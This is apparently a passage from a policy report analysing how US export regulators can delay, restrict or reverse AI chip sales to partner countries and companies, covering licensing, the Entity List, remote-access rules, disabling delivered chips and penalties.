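Companies have little chance of overturning these decisions in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS can therefore change its rules without public notice or delay. The exemption also means that a company usually has to argue that BIS went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.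 Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, tried this after BIS put it on the Entity List over forced labor. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the listing.

### Holding up one sale

Delaying a license is the easiest measure for BIS because the agency doesn't have to justify a decision. *Part 750* of the EAR, which covers license applications, gives BIS 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the president. Defense, Energy and State can also review the application, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. BIS treats silence as no objection. If the agencies disagree, the dispute can go through three interagency committees before it reaches the president.

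However, the 90-day clock pauses while BIS questions the applicant, if the applicant agrees to the delay, and an applicant that wants a license has little reason to refuse. The clock can also pause for a pre-license check, in which US officials verify who the buyer is. If the buyer's government blocks the check, BIS can count that against the application. The clock can also pause while the State Department asks that government for assurances about how the buyer will use the chips. Washington can therefore still get assurances from a partner government as part of a license, even though BIS has abolished the data center program that provided for such assurances.

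If BIS intends to deny a license application, it sends the applicant a letter explaining why, as far as national security allows, and what changes might get it approved. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final 45 days after the letter unless BIS reverses its decision, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. Even if nothing pauses the review, a seller could wait about 140 days for a final denial. The foreign buyer often isn't the applicant, so it has to rely on the seller to argue on its behalf.

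BIS can send a letter requiring a license for a sale that wouldn't otherwise need one. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* allows this for sales that carry an "unacceptable risk" of getting around an Entity List restriction, including sales to a suspected front company. It also allows it for sales to a company that BIS has grounds to add to the Entity List but hasn't yet added. Officials can give the notice orally if they follow up in writing within two working days. The November 2026 rule gives BIS a similar power over sales to data centers that might serve restricted Chinese customers, according to National Law Review.

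Such notices can be expensive for the seller. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result. But a letter binds only the seller that receives it. If BIS wrote to Nvidia about a buyer in the Philippines, for example, an independent reseller could keep selling that buyer servers from its stock until it got its own letter, unless another rule prohibited the sales.

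BIS can revoke a license without notice. Licenses generally last four years, so a revocation can cancel a long series of planned deliveries. BIS can do this even if the partner has done nothing wrong. BIS (2011) explained that it can also revoke a license to prevent a transaction in which the United States later develops an interest, including a foreign policy interest. If the applicant lied to get the license, the license is void from the day BIS issued it, and every shipment under it was unlicensed. The license holder can appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, but the revocation normally stays in force during the appeal.

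### Cutting off one company

G42 no longer needs licenses for new chips, so BIS would probably stop its supply by removing it from the UAE list. BIS can amend the July 2026 UAE rule, or wait until April 2027, when G42's place lapses unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In 2025 BIS ended a similar privilege that let the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix receive American equipment at their chip plants in China without individual licenses. BIS described the change as closing a loophole, not as punishment for a breach, and gave the companies 120 days' notice.

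Moving G42 from licenses to a list may have ended the November 2025 security and reporting requirements for chips that arrived under those licenses. Under § 750.7(i) of the EAR, when exporters can ship goods without the license they once needed, the old license conditions stop binding both the exporter and the foreign buyer. On a plain reading, G42's conditions therefore lapsed in July 2026, unless it also accepted them in a separate agreement. The EAR still applies to the chips, and G42 remains responsible for any earlier violation. However, nothing in § 750.7(i) revives the old conditions if G42 later loses its place on the list.

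A temporary denial order can go further than removal from a list, because it can bar a company from all trade in goods subject to the EAR, not just AI chips. Under the federal regulation *§ 766.24 Temporary denials* (eCFR), BIS staff request the order from the agency's assistant secretary for export enforcement, without the company present. They must show that the order is necessary to prevent an "imminent" violation, which the regulation defines loosely as one that is either about to happen or likely to happen at some point. They can show this with evidence that past conduct was "significant, deliberate, covert and/or likely to occur again", but a "technical or negligent" lapse is not enough. An order would therefore suit a smuggling ring much better than a data center that filed a report late.

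The company can appeal the order at any time to an administrative law judge, who has 10 working days to make a recommendation. The under secretary, who heads the agency that asked for the order, then has five working days to make the final decision. The order stays in force during the appeal, which takes about three weeks.

An order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it more than once. Since BIS (2023) changed the rule, a renewal can last a year if there is a pattern of repeated or continuing violations. BIS must request a renewal at least 20 days before the order expires, and the company must file any opposition at least seven days before it expires. The company may therefore have only 13 days to prepare, but it can demand a hearing at this stage.

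BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026 instead of issuing a public denial order. A listing has no expiry date. Suppliers need a license for the goods the entry specifies, and they generally can't use license exceptions, which allow some exports without an application. The restriction also applies when the listed company is only an intermediary in the sale. Unlike a denial order, a listing still allows sales that BIS approves, and the entry states how strictly BIS will review applications.

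Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decide which companies to list. They need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS (2008) introduced this wording for a list that had begun in 1997 with companies linked to weapons of mass destruction. This is a low standard. American courts use "specific and articulable facts" for the evidence a police officer needs to stop someone briefly on the street. The officials can add a company by majority vote but can remove it only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list. Under § 744.16, a listed company can ask them in writing to reconsider, and their answer is BIS's final decision.

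BIS can also put a company on the Entity List because of its government's conduct. Under § 744.11, a host government's sustained refusal to cooperate with end-use checks can create the significant risk that justifies a listing, even if the company has no control over it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes BIS adopting this approach in October 2022. If Malaysia, for example, kept blocking checks, BIS could list a Malaysian data center operator that had been willing to allow them. This gives operators a reason to lobby their governments to cooperate, but it also punishes companies for their governments' decisions.

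Under section 744.11, BIS can't put a "U.S. person" on the Entity List, and that term includes companies organized under American law. BIS expects G42 and Core42 to become US companies if they want to keep their license-free access after April 2027. If G42, BIS's largest Emirati partner, did so by reincorporating in the United States, BIS could no longer list it and would lose one of its most convenient measures against the company. BIS could still list G42's Emirati subsidiaries or use a denial order, and American prosecutors could reach the company more easily.

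### The license requirement for five countries

With a country-wide requirement, BIS doesn't have to identify a suspicious company. The November 2026 rule added such a requirement to § 742.6 of the EAR for controlled AI chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

BIS is responsible for the rule, but Treasury and the National Security Council drafted it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). BIS announced the rule on November 16, and the requirement already applies, though the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the stated reason as "diversion risks", which is not a finding that any of the five governments broke a promise.

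BIS reviews applications case by case and, according to National Law Review, considers three things: the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. An honest company in Jakarta could therefore wait longer, or lose a sale, because BIS is dissatisfied with the Indonesian government. These considerations also suggest how a government could make approvals easier, although they apply to individual applications, not to the country's place in the rule.

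The exclusion for companies with US headquarters also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is American, so Microsoft can keep supplying its Malaysian data centers with new chips, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The remote access control still applies to excluded companies.

According to National Law Review, the exclusion depends on monthly reports, which must name every party to the transaction, their ultimate parents, the final destination and any additional end users. They must also list the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month, so BIS may not learn of a shipment made on December 1, 2026 until January 4, 2027. The reports should help investigators trace chips, but a buyer that falsely claimed to be American could receive its servers and move them before BIS saw the report.

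The rule also creates a mechanism for adding countries. BIS could already add countries by amending the EAR, but a standing mechanism makes it easier to carry out its warning to those that "tolerate evasion". The mechanism should also discourage smugglers from moving to a neighboring country, if BIS uses it quickly enough.

#### Did BIS choose the right countries?

Singapore has made the most specific objection. According to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, based on 2025 figures, Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of its chips were in use there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the vast majority of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. He added that his government knows exactly how data centers there use the chips that do arrive and can help US officials check.

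Wong is right that Nvidia's revenue figures are a poor measure of how many chips are in Singapore. But the country could still present a high diversion risk, because a company can order and pay for chips there and have them delivered somewhere else. If that is the main danger, a license requirement for chips going *to* Singapore is a poor remedy. Chips that a Singaporean trader sends straight from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in the Philippines would not go to or within any of the five countries.

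Some evidence supports the focus on Southeast Asia. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, told CNA in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies over the last two years had passed through the region. His claim doesn't cover Brazil. The C4ADS investigation of trade records also traced suspicious routes through India, which isn't among the five, although it found only small amounts. Reported cases are an imperfect guide, because investigators find more smuggling where they look for it.

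China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the definition of national security, and its commerce ministry warned of disruption to chip supply chains, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. Malaysia's trade minister, by contrast, told data center operators to comply.

US officials reassured Singapore more than they defended their choice. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, met Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, on November 17. According to a Singaporean statement, they acknowledged a "strong track record of cooperation" and agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to US technology. Singapore had publicly defended its record the day before and said it was discussing the details with Washington, Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*. Kessler's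 praise doesn't contradict the rule, because a country can cooperate well and still be a convenient place for smugglers. But it suggests that good cooperation was not enough to keep a country off the list.

### New companies with old owners

A listed company can try to keep buying through a subsidiary or a newly created company, which Kelley Drye notes has happened before. BIS can add the new company to the Entity List too, but must find it first. When BIS listed Megaspeed, it named the company's Malaysian and Thai subsidiaries separately, because listing the parent alone would not have covered them.

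BIS tried to solve this problem with the Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025. The rule automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company if listed companies together own at least 50% of it (Federal Register, 2025). For example, a company is covered if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 20%. The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If Megaspeed owned half of company A, and A owned half of company B, the rule would cover B, even though Megaspeed's indirect share of B is only 25%.

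BIS suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, after six weeks. The suspension was set to end automatically a year later. Instead, on November 9, 2026, BIS extended it through January 10, 2027, without changing the underlying rule, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). So when BIS listed Megaspeed two weeks later, the Entity List restrictions still didn't cover unlisted subsidiaries. They will after January 10 unless BIS acts again.

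Washington suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with China, in exchange for Beijing suspending its restrictions on rare earth mineral exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The US government has therefore given up, at least for now, a measure against companies that evade its controls, in a deal with the main target of the chip controls.

The Affiliates Rule included a warning sign for exporters, "Red Flag 29". Under it, an exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a buyer, but doesn't know how much, must find out or apply for a license. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that this duty continues while the rule is suspended. But BIS wrote in 2025 that it was suspending all the changes the rule had made, including those to part 732 of the EAR, which contains the red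 flags. Following the firm's advice is a sensible precaution, but the advice is hard to reconcile with BIS's statement.

Even if the rule were in force, it would miss many shell companies. It depends on ownership, not control, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) points out, so a listed company could keep 49% of a new company and appoint its whole board. A friend or former employee could also own the new company outright. BIS estimated in 2025 that suspending the rule for a year would spare exporters only 245 license applications. That could mean the rule affects few sales of any kind, or that most sellers would drop an affected customer rather than apply for a license.

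Other measures can reach companies that the ownership test misses:

- BIS can write to sellers about a suspected front company under § 744.11(c), without proving who owns it.
- BIS can list an address if several listed companies use it or if it doesn't know the name of the company there. Everyone at that address then falls under the restrictions, which may include innocent tenants.
- BIS can extend a denial order to people and companies connected to the target, including through a "position of responsibility", in the words of BIS (2010). It can do this for connections that arise after the order. A person named this way can appeal on only two questions, whether the connection exists and whether the extension is justified to prevent evasion.

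The five-country requirement probably does more than any of these against a new shell company in Singapore or Malaysia. Unless the shell can pass as American, it needs a license for controlled AI chips even if BIS has never heard of its owners. The requirement also makes violations easier to prove. Previously, investigators had to show that the chips went on to China, or that the buyer had a Chinese parent or was acting for a Chinese company. Now an unlicensed delivery to a non-American buyer in Malaysia is usually a violation in itself. Smugglers can respond by lying on the license application, buying from an American company that used the exclusion, or setting up in a country where no license is required.

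### Chips already on the way

BIS can stop an export at any stage, and under § 750.8 it can order the return or unloading of goods already en route. The order works only if it reaches someone who will obey it. An American exporter or airline almost certainly would, but a foreign carrier flying servers from Taiwan to Malaysia might not, and Malaysian customs officers follow Malaysian law. A cargo plane can also finish the journey in a few hours, which leaves little time to act. It is much easier to stop a shipment while the seller still has the chips in its warehouse.

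According to Morrison Foerster, BIS gave qualifying shipments already en route to the five countries 30 days to arrive without a license, until about December 19, 2026. Some diverted chips could arrive this way, but without a grace period, sellers that had followed the rules when they shipped would have had to recall servers mid-journey. BIS limited the opportunity for a last-minute rush by leaving only three days between the announcement and the effective date.

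### What it costs companies that followed the rules

The five-country requirement affects every non-American buyer of controlled AI chips in those countries, including buyers with no Chinese customers, while a measure against Megaspeed mainly affects Megaspeed and its suppliers. Hendrichs told CNA that the buyers affected by the requirement include telecom companies, research institutes and governments that want to own the chips behind their national AI projects. He expected "delays of months" for new projects by companies with Chinese links.

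The uncertainty can delay projects before BIS refuses anything. Operators often borrow to build data centers, and lenders want to know when the chips that will earn the money will arrive. "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits," Hendrichs said. He cited Malaysian deals that companies had put on hold before BIS announced the rule.

Investors seem to have expected the requirement to hurt data center builders. Shares in two Malaysian builders fell nearly 20% the day after the announcement, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, which relays reporting by The Edge Malaysia. One analyst said that an earlier US chip rule had delayed project awards by six to seven months. Malaysia has approved about $95 billion of data center investment since 2021, so even a temporary delay could be expensive. But the share prices fell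 on investors' first-day fears, before BIS had time to show how quickly it would process applications.

Companies that only need computing power can avoid much of the delay by renting from an American cloud provider, which still receives chips without a license. This reduces the effect on the region's AI developers but shifts business from local data center operators to their American competitors. Even a local operator with a clean record cannot qualify for license-free deliveries, because the exclusion depends on where a company is headquartered, not on how well it guards its chips.

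## What can be done about chips already delivered?

If BIS bans new sales to a company, the chips it already has keep working. They need electricity, cooling and software, but not permission from their maker. For example, being on the Entity List makes it hard for Megaspeed to buy more servers, but doesn't switch off the ones it has.

The US government can try to control who uses these chips, make them harder to maintain, demand them back or disable them remotely. BIS has put most of its recent effort into controlling who uses them.

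### A license to serve Chinese customers

The November 2026 rule's remote access control, in section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license for data centers that give companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than 12 million TPP. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the control applies when an exporter has "knowledge" that a data center does this, which includes awareness of a high probability that it does.

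The threshold applies only to the part of a data center that serves these companies. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Alibaba and stay below the threshold. It could not then rent another 100 to Tencent, because BIS counts both customers' chips toward the same threshold.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
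|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The last row may overstate how many racks stay within the threshold. It multiplies the figure for a single B300 by 72, but Nvidia rates the chips in its GB300 racks somewhat higher. Nvidia's figure for the whole rack is about 1,080 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 4.3 million per rack and puts three racks over the threshold. An operator renting exactly three racks to a Chinese company should ask BIS which figure to use.

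The threshold is low compared with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. But it measures the computing power of the rented chips, not how long the customer uses them. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s all year without exceeding it and get about 6.6 million chip-hours. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported using about 2.8 million hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but a company could probably train a capable model while staying under the threshold. It could also rent from several unconnected operators, though their data centers might count as one if it linked them for a single training run.

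According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers an intermediary that only provides AI models to a Chinese company. If a Malaysian company rents chips in a data center and sells access to its own chatbot in China, the data center's suppliers could therefore need a license.

BIS reviews applications under § 744.24 case by case, but A&O Shearman report that it presumes it will deny most applications to send controlled AI chips to companies from China and other D:5 countries. On paper, then, a Chinese company has a better chance of getting permission to rent the most powerful chips than to buy them.

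#### When the customers change after delivery

If a data center in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s to serve Thai banks and later rents 1,000 of them to Alibaba, its owner or operator needs a license, because BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer. WilmerHale points out that this applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and to American-run data centers abroad.

The operator also can't avoid US export controls by putting the chips into a foreign-made server. The EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption doesn't apply here.

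Operators that were already serving such customers before the rule have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", but it has not ordered them to disconnect Alibaba. The threat should work well against an operator that plans to keep buying American chips. An operator that has finished building and has a long contract with a Chinese customer has less to lose, although BIS could put it on the Entity List and make repairs harder.

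BIS's legal argument is weakest here, because an operator that keeps the same customers hasn't changed how it uses its chips. That may be why BIS relied on a threat.

### Can BIS regulate a computing service?

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS authority over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology, but renting out computing power is a service. BIS advised in January 2009 that such services were not subject to the EAR and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned, in a passage quoted by WilmerHale, that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

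The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, the bill that BIS had supported, in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. BIS's support for the bill is some evidence that it did not already have power over remote access. The evidence is not decisive, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they think they have, to avoid a fight in court.

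The best argument for BIS is that § 744.24 regulates what people do with chips. The EAR have long restricted how foreign buyers use American goods, for example in missile programs, and they define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use. On this view, the 2009 advice was correct that a data center exports nothing to its customer, but the data center needs a license because it has put the chips to a new use. Wiley reads the rule similarly, as narrowing the earlier position without entirely overturning it. Jones Day describes the rule as requiring licenses "based on services provided through the use of items", which is closer to an opponent's description.

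This argument works best for new shipments. If Nvidia sends chips to a data center that it knows will serve Alibaba, BIS has an export to license and can consider the end use as it would for any other product.

BIS's position is harder to defend when the customers change after delivery, because the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner and BIS has to treat a new customer as a new use. A court might accept that training a model for a Chinese developer is a different use from processing payments for a Thai bank, or it might decide that BIS had relabeled a service as a transfer. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so BIS's position is riskier than it would have been a few years ago.

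But someone would have to sue, and an operator that depends on American chips has good reason not to. The legal question also matters less if sellers set their own limits, since they need no statutory authority to choose their customers. Mint, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has told customers it won't sell to buyers that rent more than 50% of their chips to Chinese companies. For a large operator, this limit is much looser than § 744.24. A company with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's condition.

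The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of the dispute for future rentals. Lawmakers want to attach several chip proposals to the annual defense bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If the Senate doesn't pass the act before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the House will have to pass it again.

BIS could avoid much of the dispute by limiting rentals in the license before the chips ship, because the license holder would have accepted the limit as a condition of getting them. For chips that G42 receives without a license, BIS has to rely on § 744.24 or on a separate agreement with the company.

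### Chips involved in an earlier violation

Under General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, anyone who knows that goods were exported or transferred illegally may not use, sell, store, finance or service them without permission from BIS. If a smuggler sells H100s to a data center in Vietnam, for example, the prohibition could apply to the data center, a repair company that replaces a broken part and a bank that lends against the servers.

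BIS used this prohibition against Russian aircraft after the invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 it published a list of about 100 planes that had apparently flown to Russia in violation of US controls. It warned that anyone in any country who refueled them, repaired them or supplied parts for them could be breaking US law. This made it risky to fly the planes abroad, but Russian airlines kept many of them flying at home with parts taken from other planes or bought through intermediaries.

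Chips are harder to target than aircraft because they never need to leave the country. They also don't break often enough for a ban on spare parts to work quickly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips or their memory caused roughly 200 interruptions over 54 days. Even if each of these had permanently destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost fewer than 10% of its chips in a year at that rate. Other parts, such as power supplies and network equipment, fail too, but an operator can buy many of them elsewhere or take them from spare servers. A ban on software updates would leave the cluster with bugs and security holes and might prevent it from running some new models efficiently, but the existing software would still work.

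The prohibition depends on what people know, so BIS would have to tell repair companies and lenders which chips to avoid. It could publish serial numbers, as it did with the planes' tail numbers. But smugglers have already copied serial numbers to deceive inspectors, so a list could also lead repair companies to refuse legitimate servers.

General Prohibition 10 also makes the dispute over what the 2023 rule meant more consequential. If that rule always required a license for chips that a Chinese company would mainly use remotely, as BIS claims, then some data centers contain chips that their suppliers exported illegally. An operator that knows this could be violating the prohibition each day it runs them, even with new customers. BIS has so far been cautious about applying the prohibition to operators, and its May 2026 guidance spared bona fide ones for the time being. If BIS had made them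 switch off their chips, customers with no part in the violation would have lost their computing power.

### Cutting off the customer

If an American company runs the data center, the US government may not need to do anything to the chips. The operator can close a customer's account within minutes and rent the same chips to someone else. It also has assets and executives in the United States, so it is much more likely than a foreign operator to obey an order from Washington.

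Cloud companies have cut off large customers before. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was using its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The Guardian also reported that the unit had already moved its data elsewhere. A customer that needs thousands of the newest chips would find it harder to move, because few companies have that many available.

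The partner's government or courts can resist a cutoff of services. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. If the United States ordered Microsoft to stop serving an Emirati ministry, the UAE could threaten to fine the company or seize its data center there. Seizing the data center would give the UAE the chips but not necessarily a working cloud, because Microsoft controls the software and accounts from abroad. Engineers could probably wipe the servers and install other software, but this would take time and might require help from the manufacturers.

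A partner country that lets an American company run its data centers gives that company the ability to cut off the country's hospitals or banks, whatever the contract says. This is partly why governments want "sovereign" data centers of their own.

### Getting the chips back

A seller could reserve the right in the contract to buy the chips back if the buyer breaks the terms. Commerce did not mention such a right when it announced G42's approval for up to 35,000 chips. At the roughly $3.5 million per rack in Megaspeed's order, that many chips would cost about $1.7 billion new. The contract would have to specify who pays for the buy-back and how quickly the price falls as the chips age. If the price is too high, nobody will want to use the right, and if it's too low, lenders will be reluctant to accept the chips as security.

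Enforcement is the bigger problem. A seller could take the dispute to international arbitration, but this often takes more than a year, and the buyer could use the chips in the meantime. Leasing the chips instead of selling them would strengthen the seller's legal claim, but the seller still couldn't remove them if the host government objected. For example, in 2022 Western leasing companies had a contractual right to take back more than 400 planes they owned in Russia, but the Russian government let its airlines keep flying them. Most of the owners ended up seeking money from insurers or the airlines.

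US nuclear cooperation agreements include a stronger version of this right. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires most of these agreements to let the United States demand the return of nuclear material and equipment if the partner detonates a nuclear explosive or ends its agreement on international inspections. The right also covers certain material the partner produces with American supplies, such as plutonium from American fuel. The United States has had such an agreement with the UAE since 2009.

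A similar right for chips would have an advantage over a contract because the UAE itself would be obliged to return them, so Washington wouldn't have to argue about whether G42's conduct counts as the state's. Chips are also easier to ship than spent nuclear fuel, which is dangerously radioactive. But international inspectors keep detailed accounts of nuclear material, and no comparable system exists for chips. A government that demanded 35,000 chips and received 33,000 might be unable to check a claim that the rest had failed.

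The nuclear right is also expensive to use. The 2008 agreement with India requires a country that demands material back to pay fair market value for it and cover the cost of removal. The United States appears never to have enforced such a right. This could mean that the right deters violations, or that a partner willing to test a nuclear weapon would probably also refuse to return the fuel. The conditions that trigger the right are also extreme, whereas a chip agreement would have to cover lesser breaches, such as renting too much computing power to Alibaba. Governments would be more likely to disagree about whether such a breach had happened.

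### Disabling chips from a distance

If a chip could be disabled remotely, the United States wouldn't need anyone in the partner country to cooperate. In the simplest design, a "kill switch," the manufacturer sends the chip a signed command that makes it stop working. But an operator could defeat this by blocking the command or disconnecting the data center from the internet.

A better design makes the chip stop unless it receives permission to continue. The chip generates a random number, and the operator sends it to the license issuer. The issuer uses a secret key to sign a license containing that number and the amount of computing the chip may do, then sends the license back. The chip checks the signature and runs until it has used up its allowance. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old license. Disconnecting the chip doesn't help the operator, because the chip slows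 down or stops without a new license.

The length of the license determines how soon a chip stops running after the United States decides to stop renewing licenses. If licenses last 90 days and that decision comes at a random moment, a chip will run for another 45 days on average. Shorter licenses would stop chips sooner but would also make a failure of the licensing system more disruptive.

The main security objection is that someone else could use the same mechanism. An attacker who stole the signing key could issue licenses to smugglers, and one who took down the licensing system could shut down data centers across several countries. A mistake could also cause a shutdown. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airports. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August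 2025 that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control and an invitation to attackers.

Designers could reduce these risks by requiring several organizations to approve a shutdown, or by slowing the chip instead of stopping it. Neither change removes the political objection that a partner would be paying billions of dollars for equipment Washington could disable in an unrelated dispute. The partner might prefer a weaker Chinese chip, although it would have to trust that chip's maker too. Suspicion alone can hurt sales. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied there were any.

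It is mostly too late to add a licensing system to chips already delivered. Nvidia might be able to add one to some of them through a software update, but an operator that intended to break the terms would refuse to install it. The United States would have to require the system before delivery. According to The Standard, the Chip Security Act would require only location tracking and reports of suspected diversion.

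### How quickly does a frozen cluster lose its value?

Suppose the United States stops all new shipments to a partner but can't do anything about its existing chips. The partner's share of the world's AI computing power falls as other countries install more. If the partner starts with a share $s_0$ and the world's stock grows by a factor of $g$ each year, its share after $t$ years is:

$$s_t = \frac{s_0}{g^t}$$

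Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's stock of AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a partner that held 3% of the stock and added no chips would have 0.9% after one year and 0.3% after two. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the partner would still have 0.75% after two years.

A delivered cluster's absolute computing capacity barely changes over time. If G42 received all 35,000 of its approved GB300 chips and ran them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, in about eight days it could do as much computation as Epoch AI estimates the original GPT-4's training required. Two years later, the chips that hadn't failed could still run at the same speed.

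The cluster may even become more useful as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, the same cluster could train a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. The partner would need to know the newer methods, but developers publish many of them. It could also download and run open models instead of training its own.

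Whether a freeze is enough depends on what the United States is worried about. If it mainly wants to stay ahead of China in AI, a diverted cluster matters much less after two years. But in the November 2026 rule, BIS also cited cyber-espionage and the development of weapons of mass destruction. Those dangers depend on what a model can do, not on how it compares with the best American one, and a freeze alone wouldn't reduce them.

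## Who can be fined or prosecuted, and what will the partner government do itself?

BIS can stop chip supplies to a partner company without proving that the company broke a rule. To punish the company or its employees, the US government has to prove a violation and then find money it can collect or a person it can arrest. The partner government can usually do both more easily, but it may lack a suitable law or have political reasons to hold back.

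### Fines and prison sentences

The Export Control Reform Act provides for civil and criminal penalties. BIS can impose civil ones itself, without showing that anyone meant to break the rules. The maximum civil fine $F$ for each violation depends on the value $V$ of the transaction:

$$F = \max(\$374{,}474,\; 2V)$$

BIS adjusts the fixed amount for inflation and set it at $374,474 in January 2025. For AI chips the second term usually matters more, because a single rack can cost millions. A company that sent $100 million of servers to China without a license could face a civil fine of $200 million. It is less clear what $V$ would be if a data center in Malaysia broke the November 2026 rule by taking on Alibaba as a customer. BIS could use the price of the rental contract or the value of the chips, and the chips might be worth much more.

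Criminal penalties require a willful violation. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for a person, up to 20 years in prison. A general federal law also lets a judge set the fine at twice what the offender gained, so a company that made $50 million from smuggling could face a fine of $100 million. Courts can take the smuggled goods and the proceeds as well.

Three recent settlements over sales to China show how much the fines vary relative to the trade:

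| Company | What it sold | Value of the sales | Total penalty | Penalty relative to sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | Hard drives for Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Cadence (2025) | Chip design tools for a military university | About $45 million | About $140 million | About 310% |
| Applied Materials (2026) | Chipmaking equipment for SMIC | About $126 million | About $252 million | 200% |

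Seagate paid about a seventh of the civil maximum, in installments over five years. BIS said this was still more than twice the company's profit on the sales. Applied Materials paid the full civil maximum. Cadence pleaded guilty, so its total also includes criminal penalties.

All three companies are run from California, so they could hardly ignore a US penalty. But two of the cases involved operations in partner countries. BIS's order against Seagate also named its Singapore subsidiary, and Applied Materials had sent equipment to China through South Korea.

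### Reaching companies and people abroad

The EAR apply to foreigners who handle controlled goods, even outside the United States. Collecting a fine from them is harder, because courts in one country generally don't enforce another country's penalties. American prosecutors can seize money that a foreign company keeps in the United States and, in some cases, money in a foreign bank's American accounts. A Malaysian data center operator that banks in Kuala Lumpur and has no American assets could refuse to pay.

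BIS's best option is to make future supply conditional on paying the fine. In April 2018 it banned American exports to ZTE, a Chinese telecom equipment maker that had lied to BIS after admitting illegal shipments to Iran. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and accept a BIS-chosen compliance team for 10 years.

A partner company that depends on Nvidia chips would be under similar pressure to ZTE, although ZTE was not a partner company. A settlement could also give BIS continuing access to the company's records. Seagate, for example, accepted several years of audits and a suspended export ban that BIS could activate if Seagate broke the terms. G42's old license conditions may have lapsed, but a settlement after a violation could impose security and audit duties that the July 2026 UAE rule doesn't contain.

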